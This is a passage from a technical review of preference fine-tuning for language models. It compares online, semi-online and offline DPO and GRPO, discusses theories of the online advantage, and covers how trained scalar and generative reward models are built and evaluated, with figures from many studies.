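|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved over half of online DPO's gain on Math500, but only about a quarter on AlpacaEval. The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered much less than whether the responses were sampled from the model during training.

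On mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates (s = 100) was as good as refreshing after every one. Open-ended training needed more frequent refreshes, because at s = 100 it was too unstable with the settings used. At s = 5 it came close to fully online training on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. At s = 10 it kept up on AlpacaEval but fell seven points behind on Arena-Hard. That drop may reflect the evaluator more than the training, because an older version of GPT-4 scored the two models almost the same on Arena-Hard (59.4 and 60.1).

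One pass over the 1,000 prompts takes about 32 updates, so s = 10 means roughly three refreshes per pass. Iterative DPO refreshes less often but can still help. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3 gained from a second round on its own new responses, although that round also meant more training.

Some of the improvement on open-ended requests may reflect the reward model's biases. Responses grew longer during the semi-online and online runs because Athene-RM-8B tends to score longer responses higher. Lanchantin and colleagues compensated by choosing checkpoints on a length-normalised reward, and their AlpacaEval scores also correct for length. More seriously, online training on WildChat alone cut Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Mixing in mathematics prompts prevented this, giving 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval. They didn't report the same test for offline DPO, so the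 narrow choice of prompts or the reward model might cause the drop whether or not responses are freshly sampled.

### When fresh responses matter most

An earlier study, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024), found that whether fresh sampling is worthwhile depends on how likely the starting model is to write the best responses.

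One study used artificial tasks in which the true reward depended only on a response's length. In one task, shorter was always better, and the starting model rarely wrote very short responses. In another, the ideal was the average length in the dataset, which the model already tended to produce. The study varied how fresh the training data was by sampling between 64 and 256 responses at a time and then training on them 64 at a time. With 256, the policy had already been updated three times before it was trained on the last 64.

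PPO improved faster with fresher samples on a task that rewarded short responses, but freshness made little difference on a task that rewarded average length. The advantage of fresh samples was largest on a third task, which also rewarded short responses but had preference data consisting mostly of responses much shorter than the starting model's. DPO also did better with fresh pairs than offline on both tasks that rewarded short responses, and about equally well either way on the other.

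Length is simpler and easier to learn than real preferences. But fresher samples also led to higher rewards in a more realistic test, which used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and a reward model in place of human preferences.

Tajwar and colleagues also found that a policy can learn from the same responses more than once. PPO did about as well with eight updates on each batch as with one. A simpler method, which imitates the highest-scoring of several samples, improved with two updates per batch but got worse with many. Reuse harms PPO less, probably because PPO clips its updates. Lanchantin and colleagues' semi-online results also suggest that training on somewhat out-of-date responses does little harm.

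### The cost in computing and labels

Online training has to generate and label new responses throughout the run, whereas offline training can generate them once and reuse them on every pass through the prompts. Lanchantin and colleagues' runs on open-ended tasks made about 47 passes through 1,000 prompts over 1,500 updates. They reserved eight H200 graphics processors for generation, alongside 32 for training.

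Semi-online training makes better use of the hardware. Between refreshes, the generating model can use older weights, so it can process many prompts in parallel while training continues. With a refresh at every training step (s = 1), generation has to wait for each update.

Some of the generated text cannot be used for training, because a mathematics prompt yields a preference pair only if the policy answers it correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped about half of the prompts in each batch for this reason.

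Online runs can also be unstable. On mathematics, keeping the reference model fixed made responses more likely to shrink until performance collapsed. Periodically replacing the reference model with a newer copy of the policy reduced this risk, but it also lets the policy drift further from the starting model, because the KL penalty then measures distance from the newer copy.

If people supply the labels, their time may cost more than the computing, in which case online sampling could save money. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. It simulated the human labeller with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices.

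They use "offline" in a different sense. In their offline version, the starting model writes all the responses that get labels, and those labels are used to train a smaller reward model, which then stays fixed. The policy still generates new responses during training, and the reward model scores them. The offline and online versions therefore differ in whether the reward model gets fresh labels. This matters because, as Guo and colleagues point out, a reward model trained on old responses brings the mismatch back into online training.

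A periodic version collects new labels with an updated policy every 25,600 comparisons and then retrains both models from scratch, which takes a lot of compute if the intervals are short. The online version adjusts both models slightly after every 64 comparisons. The full algorithm adds a method for choosing informative comparisons, and with fewer than 20,000 labels it matched offline training on 200,000.

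This tenfold saving depends on details of the training algorithm as well as on fresh sampling. In the paper's tests, models trained with earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. In these algorithms, each response receives a training signal equal to its predicted chance of beating the other response, minus a half. A response with a 70% chance gets +0.2, and its opponent gets −0.2. Adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented the deterioration. The simulated person also graded the final models, so it is unclear whether real people would see the same gains.

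Asghari and colleagues project that their algorithm would do as well with a million labels as offline training would with a billion. A billion is 5,000 times the number of labels in their largest offline run, so this projection is little more than a guess.

### Finding responses the policy rarely writes

Sampling from the policy can't help it learn a good response that it never produces. A response with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sampled will appear in about one pair in 500, but a much rarer one may never appear in an online run, just as it may be missing from a fixed dataset.

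Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, call this passive exploration, because the policy finds new responses only through the randomness of its own sampling. They cite a proof that the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with 1/β. The formula for the optimal policy shows why. Suppose one response has a reward one point higher than all the others, which are equally good. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives that response about half the time even if the starting model writes it only once in 22,000 attempts. With β = 0.05, it does so even if the starting model writes it only once in 485 million attempts. Until the policy samples that response, nothing in the labels pushes the policy towards it.

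Training can make the problem worse by reducing the variety of the model's responses. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, the policy's next-token distribution became much more concentrated in every online and semi-online run. Data from other sources can help because, as Zhao and colleagues note, it can expose a model to behaviour it wouldn't yet produce reliably. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that a weak starting model can learn more from a fixed dataset than from its own responses.

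Exploration methods instead try to make the policy sample more widely. Many use a principle called optimism, which means treating an uncertain option as if it were good until evidence shows otherwise. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) gives the general formula for one family of these methods. After each round, they fit a reward function r by solving

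maximise over r: −L(r) + α · max_π J(r, π)

Here L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons so far, J(r, π) is the usual RLHF objective, and α sets the strength of the bonus. Among reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, the bonus favours the one with the highest achievable value of J. The comparisons constrain the rewards of labelled responses, so this optimism should raise the estimated rewards of unlabelled ones. The policy then samples those responses, and if the labels show that an estimate was too high, the next round corrects it. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) builds optimism into online DPO by adding a term to the loss, without a separate reward model.

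Li and colleagues prove that with the usual KL penalty, this general formula leads to the same set of policies with or without the bonus. Comparisons determine only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward for a prompt changes neither the fit to the comparisons nor the resulting policy, but it raises the best achievable result by 10. Training can therefore increase the bonus without encouraging any new responses. With several other measures of divergence, the bonus favours responses that the starting model already writes often, which is the opposite of its purpose. The proof concerns the general formula, and actual implementations differ from it.

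The paper's version adds a correction based on the starting model's probabilities, which makes the bonus larger for responses that model rarely writes. It needs no extra sampling. In the paper's experiments, it generally did better than iterative DPO without a bonus, and the policy sampled more responses that the starting model was unlikely to write.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) criticises earlier exploration bonuses because they often rely on averages over the current policy's responses, although online DPO learns mostly from comparisons it has already collected. Its method, DEPO, represents those comparisons as vectors and gives a larger bonus in directions that few of them cover. The paper reports better results than strong online baselines.

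A more direct approach is to estimate how uncertain the reward model is. Li and colleagues thought this generally took too much computation for large language models. Asghari and colleagues have since done it with their 9-billion-parameter model by attaching an ensemble of small networks to the reward model's main network. The ensemble produces a reward and an uncertainty estimate, and the algorithm uses the uncertainty estimate to choose which responses to compare.

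All of these methods depend on accurate labels for unfamiliar responses. In the loops that Li et al. and Asghari et al. describe, an unusual response with an inflated reward soon gets a new label, which can bring the estimate down. A reward model that stays fixed throughout training is never corrected this way, and it is likely to be least accurate on the responses that exploration is meant to find.

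## What explains the gap between online and offline training

Online training's advantage is hard to explain when a reward model labels the responses. The reward model learned from the same pairs as the offline method, so its labels add no new human judgements. Passing data through a model cannot add information about whatever the data measure, a result known in information theory as the data processing inequality. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, point out that one would therefore expect the two methods to perform about equally well.

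In most reinforcement learning, online training has an obvious advantage because it provides new information. A program that learns a game by playing it, for example, receives the true score of everything it tries. Tang and colleagues note that online preference training has only a model's estimate of the score, based on existing preference pairs. If errors in that estimate are the main limit on training, the online method might have little or no advantage.

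### One loss, two sources of responses

To find out which policy was better, Tang and colleagues needed a substitute for human judgement that could compare any two responses on demand. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on human labels, used it to relabel every pair in the original datasets, and treated its preferences as ground truth.

The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online method used the pairs to train a proxy preference model of the same size, which then ranked the responses the policy generated during training. The golden model graded the resulting policies but was not used to train them.

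Both methods minimised the same loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO). Let ρ again be the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios, log(π/π_ref). The IPO loss for a pair is

(ρ − 1/(2β))²

The DPO loss keeps falling as ρ grows, while the IPO loss is lowest at ρ = 1/(2β) and rises beyond it. With β = 0.1, the default in these experiments, the IPO loss is lowest at ρ = 5, where the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are e⁵, or about 148, times what they were under the starting model. With β = 1, it is lowest at ρ = 0.5, where the odds are only 1.65 times what they were.

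The comparison covered four datasets: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and side-by-side votes from Chat Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The golden model compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent. This opponent had been trained online with the golden model labelling its responses, an advantage that none of the tested policies had. Tang and colleagues plotted win rate against KL divergence from the starting model. They tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline method but used only one configuration for the online method, so any bias from tuning favoured offline training.

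On all four datasets, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, as expected from over-optimisation. At the same divergence, the online policy generally had a higher win rate, and its peak was higher on every dataset. The difference was largest for summarisation and helpfulness.

### Replaying an online run in a different order

One possible explanation for the gap is that online training uses a wider range of responses, because they come from many versions of the policy. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair of responses from an online run, with the proxy's labels, and used them as an offline dataset.

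Training on the saved batches in their original order repeats the online run, since the starting model and every update are the same. The match was close, but losing one or two batches made the learning curves diverge drastically. Tang and colleagues then shuffled the batches. The offline run still had the same prompts, responses and labels as the online run, but a response from the final policy might now appear at the start of training.

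Training on the shuffled data worked barely better than training on the original offline dataset, except on Chat Arena, where it came close to the online result. On the other datasets, the policy therefore had to see the right responses at about the time it was writing similar ones.

The timing did not have to be exact, since performance dropped only when the shuffling went beyond a small amount. This fits the results of Lanchantin and colleagues, whose semi-online runs did well with responses that were several updates old.

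A pair from late in the run might compare two good summaries in a style the starting model hardly ever uses. Early in training, learning from that pair mostly changes the probability of text the policy wouldn't write anyway. By the time the policy writes that way, a shuffled run may have already used the pair and moved on to older, worse summaries.

### Training on better responses

Tang and colleagues also tested whether offline training did worse because mediocre models wrote the responses in its datasets. They built a new dataset in which the final online policy, which had a high win rate, wrote both responses to every prompt and the golden model labelled the pairs. The responses were better than those in the original dataset, and the labels were more reliable than those in the online run. Even so, offline training on the new dataset improved the starting model only slightly, and win rates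 stayed low.

This result conflicts with the theory behind IPO. If μ is the policy that wrote the dataset, the loss should lead to

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^{p(y ≻ μ)/β}

where p(y ≻ μ) is the chance that response y beats one written by μ. Tang and colleagues read this as an improvement on μ, but the trained policies were far worse than the one that wrote their data. They suspect that the derivation fails because it assumes that μ could have written any response, whereas in practice μ covers only a small part of the possible responses.

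Results from two further datasets suggested that offline training works better when the data includes responses similar to the starting model's. One dataset paired responses from the starting model with responses from the online policy after 800 steps. The other paired responses from the online policy after 800 steps with its responses after 4,000 steps. Both had a clear difference in quality within each pair, but offline training did better on the first. The original dataset was also hard to beat, and its responses resembled the starting model's because Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned that model on both responses in every pair.

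These findings favour training on data close to what the policy already generates, but they come from a starting model that could already produce reasonable responses. Sun and colleagues showed with Zephyr that a weaker model can learn more from a fixed dataset than from its own responses.

### Classifying responses and writing them

A policy trained with IPO or DPO can also act as a classifier, by picking whichever response has the higher implicit reward. Offline training optimises this ability, so the gap may arise because offline policies are not accurate enough as classifiers.

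In the experiments, offline policies agreed with the golden model on 60 to 70% of the dataset's pairs, while online policies, which wrote better responses, agreed on slightly less than half. Among the offline policies, this accuracy had little correlation with win rate. Training an offline policy to classify the pairs more accurately is therefore unlikely to improve its responses much.

Tang and colleagues attribute the online policies' poor ranking accuracy to the changing data. An online policy's responses change as it learns, so it never trains on one set long enough to learn to rank it. However, each update acts on responses that the policy is currently likely to write. An offline policy can rank the dataset correctly while both responses in a pair become less likely, so its writing improves only indirectly.

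No policy, online or offline, ranked its own responses significantly better than chance. The proxy was much more reliable, classifying 70 to 90% of its training pairs correctly. It also remained the most accurate on responses from the online run, although its accuracy fell as the policy drifted from the original data.

### Other losses and larger models

The gap might come from the loss, since IPO and DPO train the policy to make the rejected response less likely as well as the chosen one more likely. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simpler method called Best-of-2, which fine-tunes the policy only on the chosen response in each pair. Online training was still better on two of the three datasets they reported. On the third, Chat Arena, offline training did about as well, and slightly better at high KL divergence.

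With this loss, however, training on shuffled data from an online run worked as well as training online. The order of the data made little difference, although it had mattered for IPO. One possible reason is that imitating a good response is useful at any stage, whereas the effect of making a bad response less likely depends on which responses become more likely instead, and so on what else the policy is likely to write. Tang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

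They also trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters, keeping the 770-million-parameter proxy. As the policies grew, the performance of offline training on the shuffled online data came much closer to that of online training on two of the three datasets. Offline training on the original data caught up more slowly. Larger models may therefore depend less on the order of the data but still benefit from responses that only an online run produces. Three model sizes are too few to tell whether the remaining gap would close with even larger policies.

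### What small models and synthetic labels leave untested

All the models in this study come from T5, an older Google model family, and even the largest policy is small by current standards. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger pre-trained models might change the conclusions. They also didn't vary the quality of the starting model, which made a large difference in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

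The synthetic labels are a bigger limitation. A single golden model is far more consistent than a group of people, so its preferences may be easier for a smaller T5 model to learn. The proxy and the golden model could also share errors. An online policy that exploited those errors would score well with both, and the study had no human raters to catch it. The experiments also used only training prompts, so they don't show how either method handles new ones. They isolate the effect of sampling well, but the size of the gap could be quite different with human preferences.

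### Coverage and the KL penalty

In 2024, Song, Swamy and colleagues, in *The Importance of Online Data*, offered a mathematical explanation based on coverage. They measure coverage by how many times more likely a policy can make a response than the starting model does:

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

Global coverage means that one constant C limits this ratio for every response under every possible policy. One possible policy always produces the starting model's least likely response, so C must be at least 1 divided by that response's probability. If the starting model gives each token in a hundred-token response a 10% chance, the response has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and C must be at least 10¹⁰⁰. Local coverage requires the limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model, so C can be much smaller.

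Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage for any guarantee of performance, while online RLHF needs only local coverage, provided that the reward model's scores are bounded. If ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the dataset's responses, the shortfall from the best possible policy is at most of the order of

- C_global · √ε for DPO
- C_local · √ε for online RLHF

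The proof that DPO can fail uses three possible answers. In the earlier example, the starting model gives answers A and B half the time each, and the best policy with β = 1 gives A 73% of the time and B 27%. The proof then adds a nonsensical answer C, which the starting model never gives. A policy that gives A 66% of the time, B 24% and C 10% has almost exactly the same ratio of A to B as the best policy, so its DPO loss is essentially the same. But its true KL penalty is infinite, because it sometimes gives an answer that was impossible under the starting model. The DPO loss doesn't reflect this penalty because C doesn't appear in the dataset.

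An online policy that produced C 10% of the time would soon sample it, and the KL penalty would lower its probability without anyone having to label it. In a real language model the penalty would be large rather than infinite, but responses that are very unlikely under the reference model cause the same problem.

Bounded scores matter because a reward model could otherwise give C a score large enough to outweigh the KL penalty. If scores can't exceed R′ in size, the online policy's KL divergence from the starting model is at most 2R′/β. With scores between −2 and 2 and β = 0.1, this limit is 40, which still allows the policy to move far from the starting model, so local coverage could be poor in practice too. Developers often clip or normalise a reward model's scores, while DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit.

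The theory suggests that fresh responses could help even without labels, and Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). HyPO applies the DPO loss to a fixed dataset and calculates the KL penalty using responses sampled from the current policy. It does not use a reward model or judge to label these responses.

On Reddit summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4% for DPO. HyPO's KL divergence was 49, and DPO's was 69. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rates were 46.4% for HyPO and 42.2% for DPO. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 scores were 30.7% for HyPO and 28.4% for DPO. Some of the benefit of online sampling therefore comes from restraining the policy better, which requires no new preference labels.

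HyPO still did worse than PPO on summarisation. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not explain the whole advantage of online training, and suggest that the learned reward function might generalise better than DPO's implicit reward.

Tang and colleagues' replay experiment tested whether the online run's responses form a better dataset. Song and colleagues' theory instead concerns how much coverage each method needs when both start with the same data. Shuffling also weakens the restraint on the policy, because the ρ² term in the IPO loss, like the one in the approximation of DPO, works as a KL penalty only on responses close to the policy's own. The poor results of the shuffled runs are therefore compatible with Song and colleagues' theory.

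### How coverage can improve during training

Song and colleagues treat coverage as a fixed property of the starting model. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, treat it as changing while the policy trains. They analyse iterative DPO with a perfect labeller, which ranks each new batch of pairs according to the true preferences.

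If the batches are large enough, each new policy is closer to the best one, so it generates more of the responses the best policy would. This makes the next batch more informative and the following policy closer still, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

To bring the error down to ε, an offline learner whose pairs all come from the starting model needs, in the worst case, a number of comparisons of the order of

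C / ε²

where C measures how poorly the starting model, or a policy at a similar distance, might cover the best policy. Online DPO needs about

max(R²/ε², C · log(R/ε))

where R limits how far the best policy's parameters can be from the starting model's. Take C = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the offline learner needs about a million comparisons and the online learner about 46,000. Online training still can't avoid poor coverage altogether, since its first batch has to come from the starting model and must contain roughly C comparisons.

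Kim and colleagues also describe a method that removes this dependence on coverage by drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a distribution designed in advance to include informative comparisons. In theory, two rounds are then enough. The designed half can be prepared before training starts, so the result supports careful offline data collection as well as online sampling. The method would be difficult to apply directly to a large language model because it computes the design separately for every prompt and assumes a fixed set of numerical features for every response.

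These results assume that the labeller provides new, correct information in every round. People could do this, as could an AI judge whose preferences the developer wants the policy to learn. The proxy in Tang and colleagues' online runs did not meet this condition, because it was trained only on the original pairs. Kim and colleagues note that if the labeller is wrong, the policy converges to the labeller's preferences. Their theory can explain why new labels on new responses are so valuable, but not why old labels become more useful when a reward model is trained on them first.

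### When judging is easier than writing

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) favour the generation–verification gap as the explanation for the difference between online and offline training. On many tasks, recognising a good response is easier than producing one. For example, a reader can often tell that a summary leaves out the main point without being able to write a good summary.

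If judging responses is easier than generating them, a fairly simple reward model can learn to do it well from a limited number of pairs. Online training then searches for policies that score highly under that model, which rules out many policies that fit the original pairs but imply strange or complicated preferences. Offline DPO has to search among those policies too, because it fits a policy directly to the labels without first learning a simple reward.

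The argument doesn't violate the data processing inequality. The preference pairs contain the same information either way, but a learner with limited data may recover more of it by first learning to judge responses, which is easier than learning to write them. If this explanation is right, the online advantage should be smaller on tasks where judging is as hard as writing, or where writing is simple enough for a policy to learn directly from the pairs.

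Tang and colleagues' results give this explanation some support, because the proxy classified pairs more accurately than an offline policy of the same size trained on the same labels. But the proxy also had the advantage of reading both responses together, while a policy computes an implicit reward for each one separately. Their replay experiment limits how much of the gap this explanation can account for. The shuffled dataset already contained the proxy's labels for every response, so the offline policy benefited from an accurate judge, but it still did much worse than the online policy.

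### Separating the labeller from the sampling

Zhang, Zhou and Cai compared an explicit and an implicit way of representing preferences. Their explicit preference model was an ordinary reward model built on the same underlying network as the policy, and their implicit one used DPO's implicit reward.

The experiments started from Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters and single-turn prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data. A golden reward model built on Mistral-7B provided the labels and graded the results. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight responses per prompt for a third of the prompts, and a preference model picked the best and worst response to each prompt to form a pair.

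The explicit model estimated the golden model's preference probabilities more accurately than the implicit one and was better at finding the best and worst of up to 16 new responses. To see how much this mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran iterative DPO with each model as the labeller. They also trained policies offline with their own method, distilled preference probability policy optimisation (DP3O), which takes its labels partly from the explicit model. The win rates below are for the 2.8-billion-parameter model and are averaged over two opponents, the starting model and the dataset's chosen responses.

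| Responses | Labels | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Original labels (DPO) | 63.26% |
| Original dataset | Explicit model's probabilities (DP3O) | 67.95% |
| Fresh, three rounds | Implicit model's choices | 66.76% |
| Fresh, three rounds | Explicit model's choices | 72.69% |
| Fresh, three rounds | Explicit model's probabilities | 74.25% |

Training on fresh responses with implicit labels improved on offline DPO by 3.5 points, and labelling them with the explicit model instead added another 5.9. In this comparison, the labeller accounted for more of the gap than the sampling did. But when the explicit model's probabilities were used to label both offline and fresh responses, using fresh responses added 6.3 points. Zhang and colleagues say DP3O performs comparably to iterative DPO, though in this table it closes only half the gap.

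Sampling provided fresher responses, but it also widened the difference within each pair. The best and worst of eight responses differ more than the paired responses in the original dataset, and this could account for some of the gain.

### How DP3O uses the preference model

DP3O first trains an explicit model on the offline pairs. For each pair, that model estimates the probability p that the chosen response is really better, and DP3O combines this with the original label to get a target:

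t = α + (1 − α) · p

It then trains the policy so that its implicit rewards give the same probability, using the loss

−t log q − (1 − t) log(1 − q)

where q is the policy's own estimate that the chosen response is better. With α = 1, this is ordinary DPO, which always tries to push q closer to 1. With α = 0, the target is the explicit model's estimate.

If the explicit model gives the chosen response a probability of p = 0.6 of being better, which is nearly a tie, the loss is lowest when that response's implicit reward is 0.41 higher than the rejected one's. With p = 0.95, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.94. With p = 0.2, which suggests the label is wrong, the policy learns to prefer the response that the dataset rejected. IPO also limits the gap, but it sets the same target for every pair.

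These estimates are useful because the labels were noisy. Zhang and colleagues drew each label from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the worse response won in roughly 30% of pairs. Each pair has only one label, but the explicit model can learn from many similar pairs that a certain kind of response usually loses. DPO variants that assume the same 30% error rate for every pair did worse than ordinary DPO (54.7% and 58.3%), so making the labels less certain wasn't enough on its own.

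Adding noise to the labels shows how much online training depends on its labeller. When Zhang and colleagues flipped each label with 30% probability, iterative DPO fell to 54.4%, while DP3O scored 59.6%. At 45%, which left very little information in the labels, offline DPO scored 37.6%, but iterative DPO dropped to 19.3% after one round and 11.3% after three. Choosing the best and worst responses with an almost useless preference model made the policy worse each round.

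DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 0.92 for DPO and 2.67 for iterative DPO. On larger models, DP3O scored modestly higher than DPO on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0, with 17.6% compared with 15.1% for Mistral-7B, and 19.3% compared with 18.2% for Llama-3-8B.

It is less certain why the explicit model fits preferences better. Zhang and colleagues argue that the reason is its much simpler output layer, which has about 2,000 parameters, compared with 103 million in the output layer of the 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They prove that a smaller class of possible functions gives a tighter limit on the error. When they trained both kinds of model on random labels, the implicit model memorised the labels almost perfectly, while the explicit model's accuracy stayed close to chance.

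This is consistent with the idea that a reward model learns simpler preferences. However, the test lasted only three passes through the data, and the explicit model might have memorised the labels with more training. Some of the explicit model's better fit in the main comparison could come from its higher learning rate. The appendix lists it as ten times the policy's, although the text describes the training settings as the same across experiments.

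### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is nearly the same as Zhang and colleagues'. If judging is easier than writing, a separate preference model should learn more from the pairs than a policy does, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Song and colleagues' explanation is compatible with both. HyPO improved on DPO by using fresh responses without new labels, while DP3O did so with better labels and no fresh responses. Each recovered part of the online advantage, so there are probably at least two causes. Neither team combined the methods to see whether the gains add together.

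The main conflict is between Zhang and colleagues' emphasis on the preference model and Tang and colleagues' replay experiment. Zhang and colleagues say Tang's team overlooked the quality of the reward model. But the shuffled data in the replay experiment already included labels from an accurate proxy, and offline training on that data barely improved. If better labels were the main cause of the gap, those runs should have done much better.

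Two differences between the studies may explain this. The first is that in Zhang and colleagues' data, the explicit model could correct for random errors in the labels. Tang and colleagues appear to have used the golden model's preferred response as the label every time, which leaves no random errors to correct. The second is that DP3O relabels responses that the starting model could plausibly have written, whereas the replayed dataset includes many from much later policies. Tang and colleagues' other experiments suggest that such later responses help little early in training, however good the labels are.

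The two studies also used different losses and models, so a direct test would have to repeat the replay experiment with noisy labels. If the preference model helps mainly by correcting errors, training on shuffled online data should then work much better than training on the original pairs. If the order of the data matters more, most of the gap between offline and online training should remain.

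## The case for a trained reward model

In most of the online experiments so far, a reward model labelled the new responses. Developers who prefer a trained reward model to a prompted judge cite its speed, precise scores and ability to learn a particular group's preferences.

### How a language model becomes a reward model

A scalar reward model is a language model with a different last layer. An ordinary language model condenses the text so far into a few thousand numbers, which its last layer turns into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, a developer replaces this layer with a much smaller one, the scalar head, which outputs a single number. The model reads a prompt and a response together, and the number it outputs at the end is the reward.

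Training then adjusts the whole network to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs. Because the network can already process language, it needs far fewer labels than one trained from scratch, but the choice of network matters. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained 120 reward models to compare starting networks. With the same preference data, the best reward model built on the pre-trained-only Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9% on their benchmark, while the best built on its Instruct version scored 72.8%. On mathematics, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct beat some that were ten times larger.

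The labels can come from an LLM instead of people. GPT-4o labelled one of the two datasets in these experiments, the Tülu 3 preference data, so training a reward model can also copy a judge's preferences into a cheaper model.

Besides scoring responses during training, a reward model can improve responses without changing the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

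### What a single score offers

A scalar reward model processes the whole response once, in a single forward pass, and outputs a number. A judge that explains its verdict needs another pass for every token it writes.

Scoring responses one at a time also avoids any effect of their order. It scales well, since ranking 64 responses takes 64 scores, while comparing every pair in both orders would take 4,032 comparisons. Scores always produce a consistent ranking, whereas separate comparisons can place A above B, B above C and C above A.

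A trained reward model also gives finer-grained scores than a prompted judge. When Malik and colleagues asked general language models to rate responses from 1 to 10, the models often gave several responses to the same prompt the same rating. GRPO compares each response's score with its group's average, so if every response in a group gets a 7, the group contributes nothing to training.

Small differences in score would be of little use if they were noise, but there is some evidence that the size of a gap carries information. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small reward model on part of a human-labelled dataset and used it to label the rest for DPO. They weighted each pair by

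2 · (σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) − 0.5)

A gap of 3 gives a weight of 0.91, a gap of 1 gives 0.46, and a tie gives zero. With a reward model trained on only 20% of the human labels, this method beat ordinary DPO trained on all of them. One of the reward models had just 125 million parameters.

The result is encouraging for anyone short of labels. However, another reward model graded the final policies, and it and the small reward model may share biases that people don't have. The experiments also ran each setting only once.

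### Accuracy where human labels exist

A reward model is most likely to outperform a prompted judge when people have already labelled many responses of the same kind. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* with votes from Arena, a site where users ask two unnamed models to build a website and choose the result they prefer. They added a scalar head to the 9-billion-parameter Qwen-3.5 and trained it on 20,160 votes. The reward model and the prompted judges both received each site's code and a record of an AI agent using the site.

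The reward model agreed with users on 70.8% of 6,858 later votes (the paper's introduction gives 70.2%), compared with 69.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, a prompted judge. The lead is narrow, and a stronger judge might do better, since Chi and colleagues chose their judges partly for their low cost. On the other hand, the reward model is small, and it was tested on newer and more advanced websites than those it was trained on.

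On questions with a right answer, the comparison depends more on the task. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested reward models and judges on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response from the same model. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, picked the correct response 69% of the time, and the best judge, Claude 3.5, 68%. Claude did better on mathematics (86% against 79%) and worse on programming (54% against 68%). With a different set of judging instructions, its average fell to 59%. A scalar reward model avoids this problem because it takes no judging instructions, but it needs more training to adopt new criteria.

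### A generative reward model step by step

Scalar reward models are often less reliable on kinds of request their training data didn't cover. Generative reward models are meant to fix this. They keep the language model's original last layer and give their verdict as text, which may be a single letter or several paragraphs of reasoning. Unlike prompted judges, they are trained on preference labels.

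In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to write two different responses to each prompt. The training pairs need no preference labels, so this stage can use a large amount of cheap data. In the second, the model reads an instruction, a prompt and two responses labelled "A" and "B", and learns to output the label of the better one.

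The second stage uses label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. If z_A and z_B are the model's scores for the two letters before it converts them into probabilities, and A is the correct answer, the loss is

−log σ(z_A − z_B) + ε · (z_A − z_B)

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, with the scores for two letters replacing the two rewards. The second term penalises overconfidence. With ε at 0.1, as in GRAM, the loss is lowest when the model gives the correct letter a probability of 90%.

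GRAM scores a single response by comparing it with a reference response that a language model wrote to the same prompt. Like Guo and colleagues' judge, it does this in both orders and averages the results. If GRAM gives the new response a 0.8 probability of being better when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the score is 0.7. PPO can then use this score as a reward.

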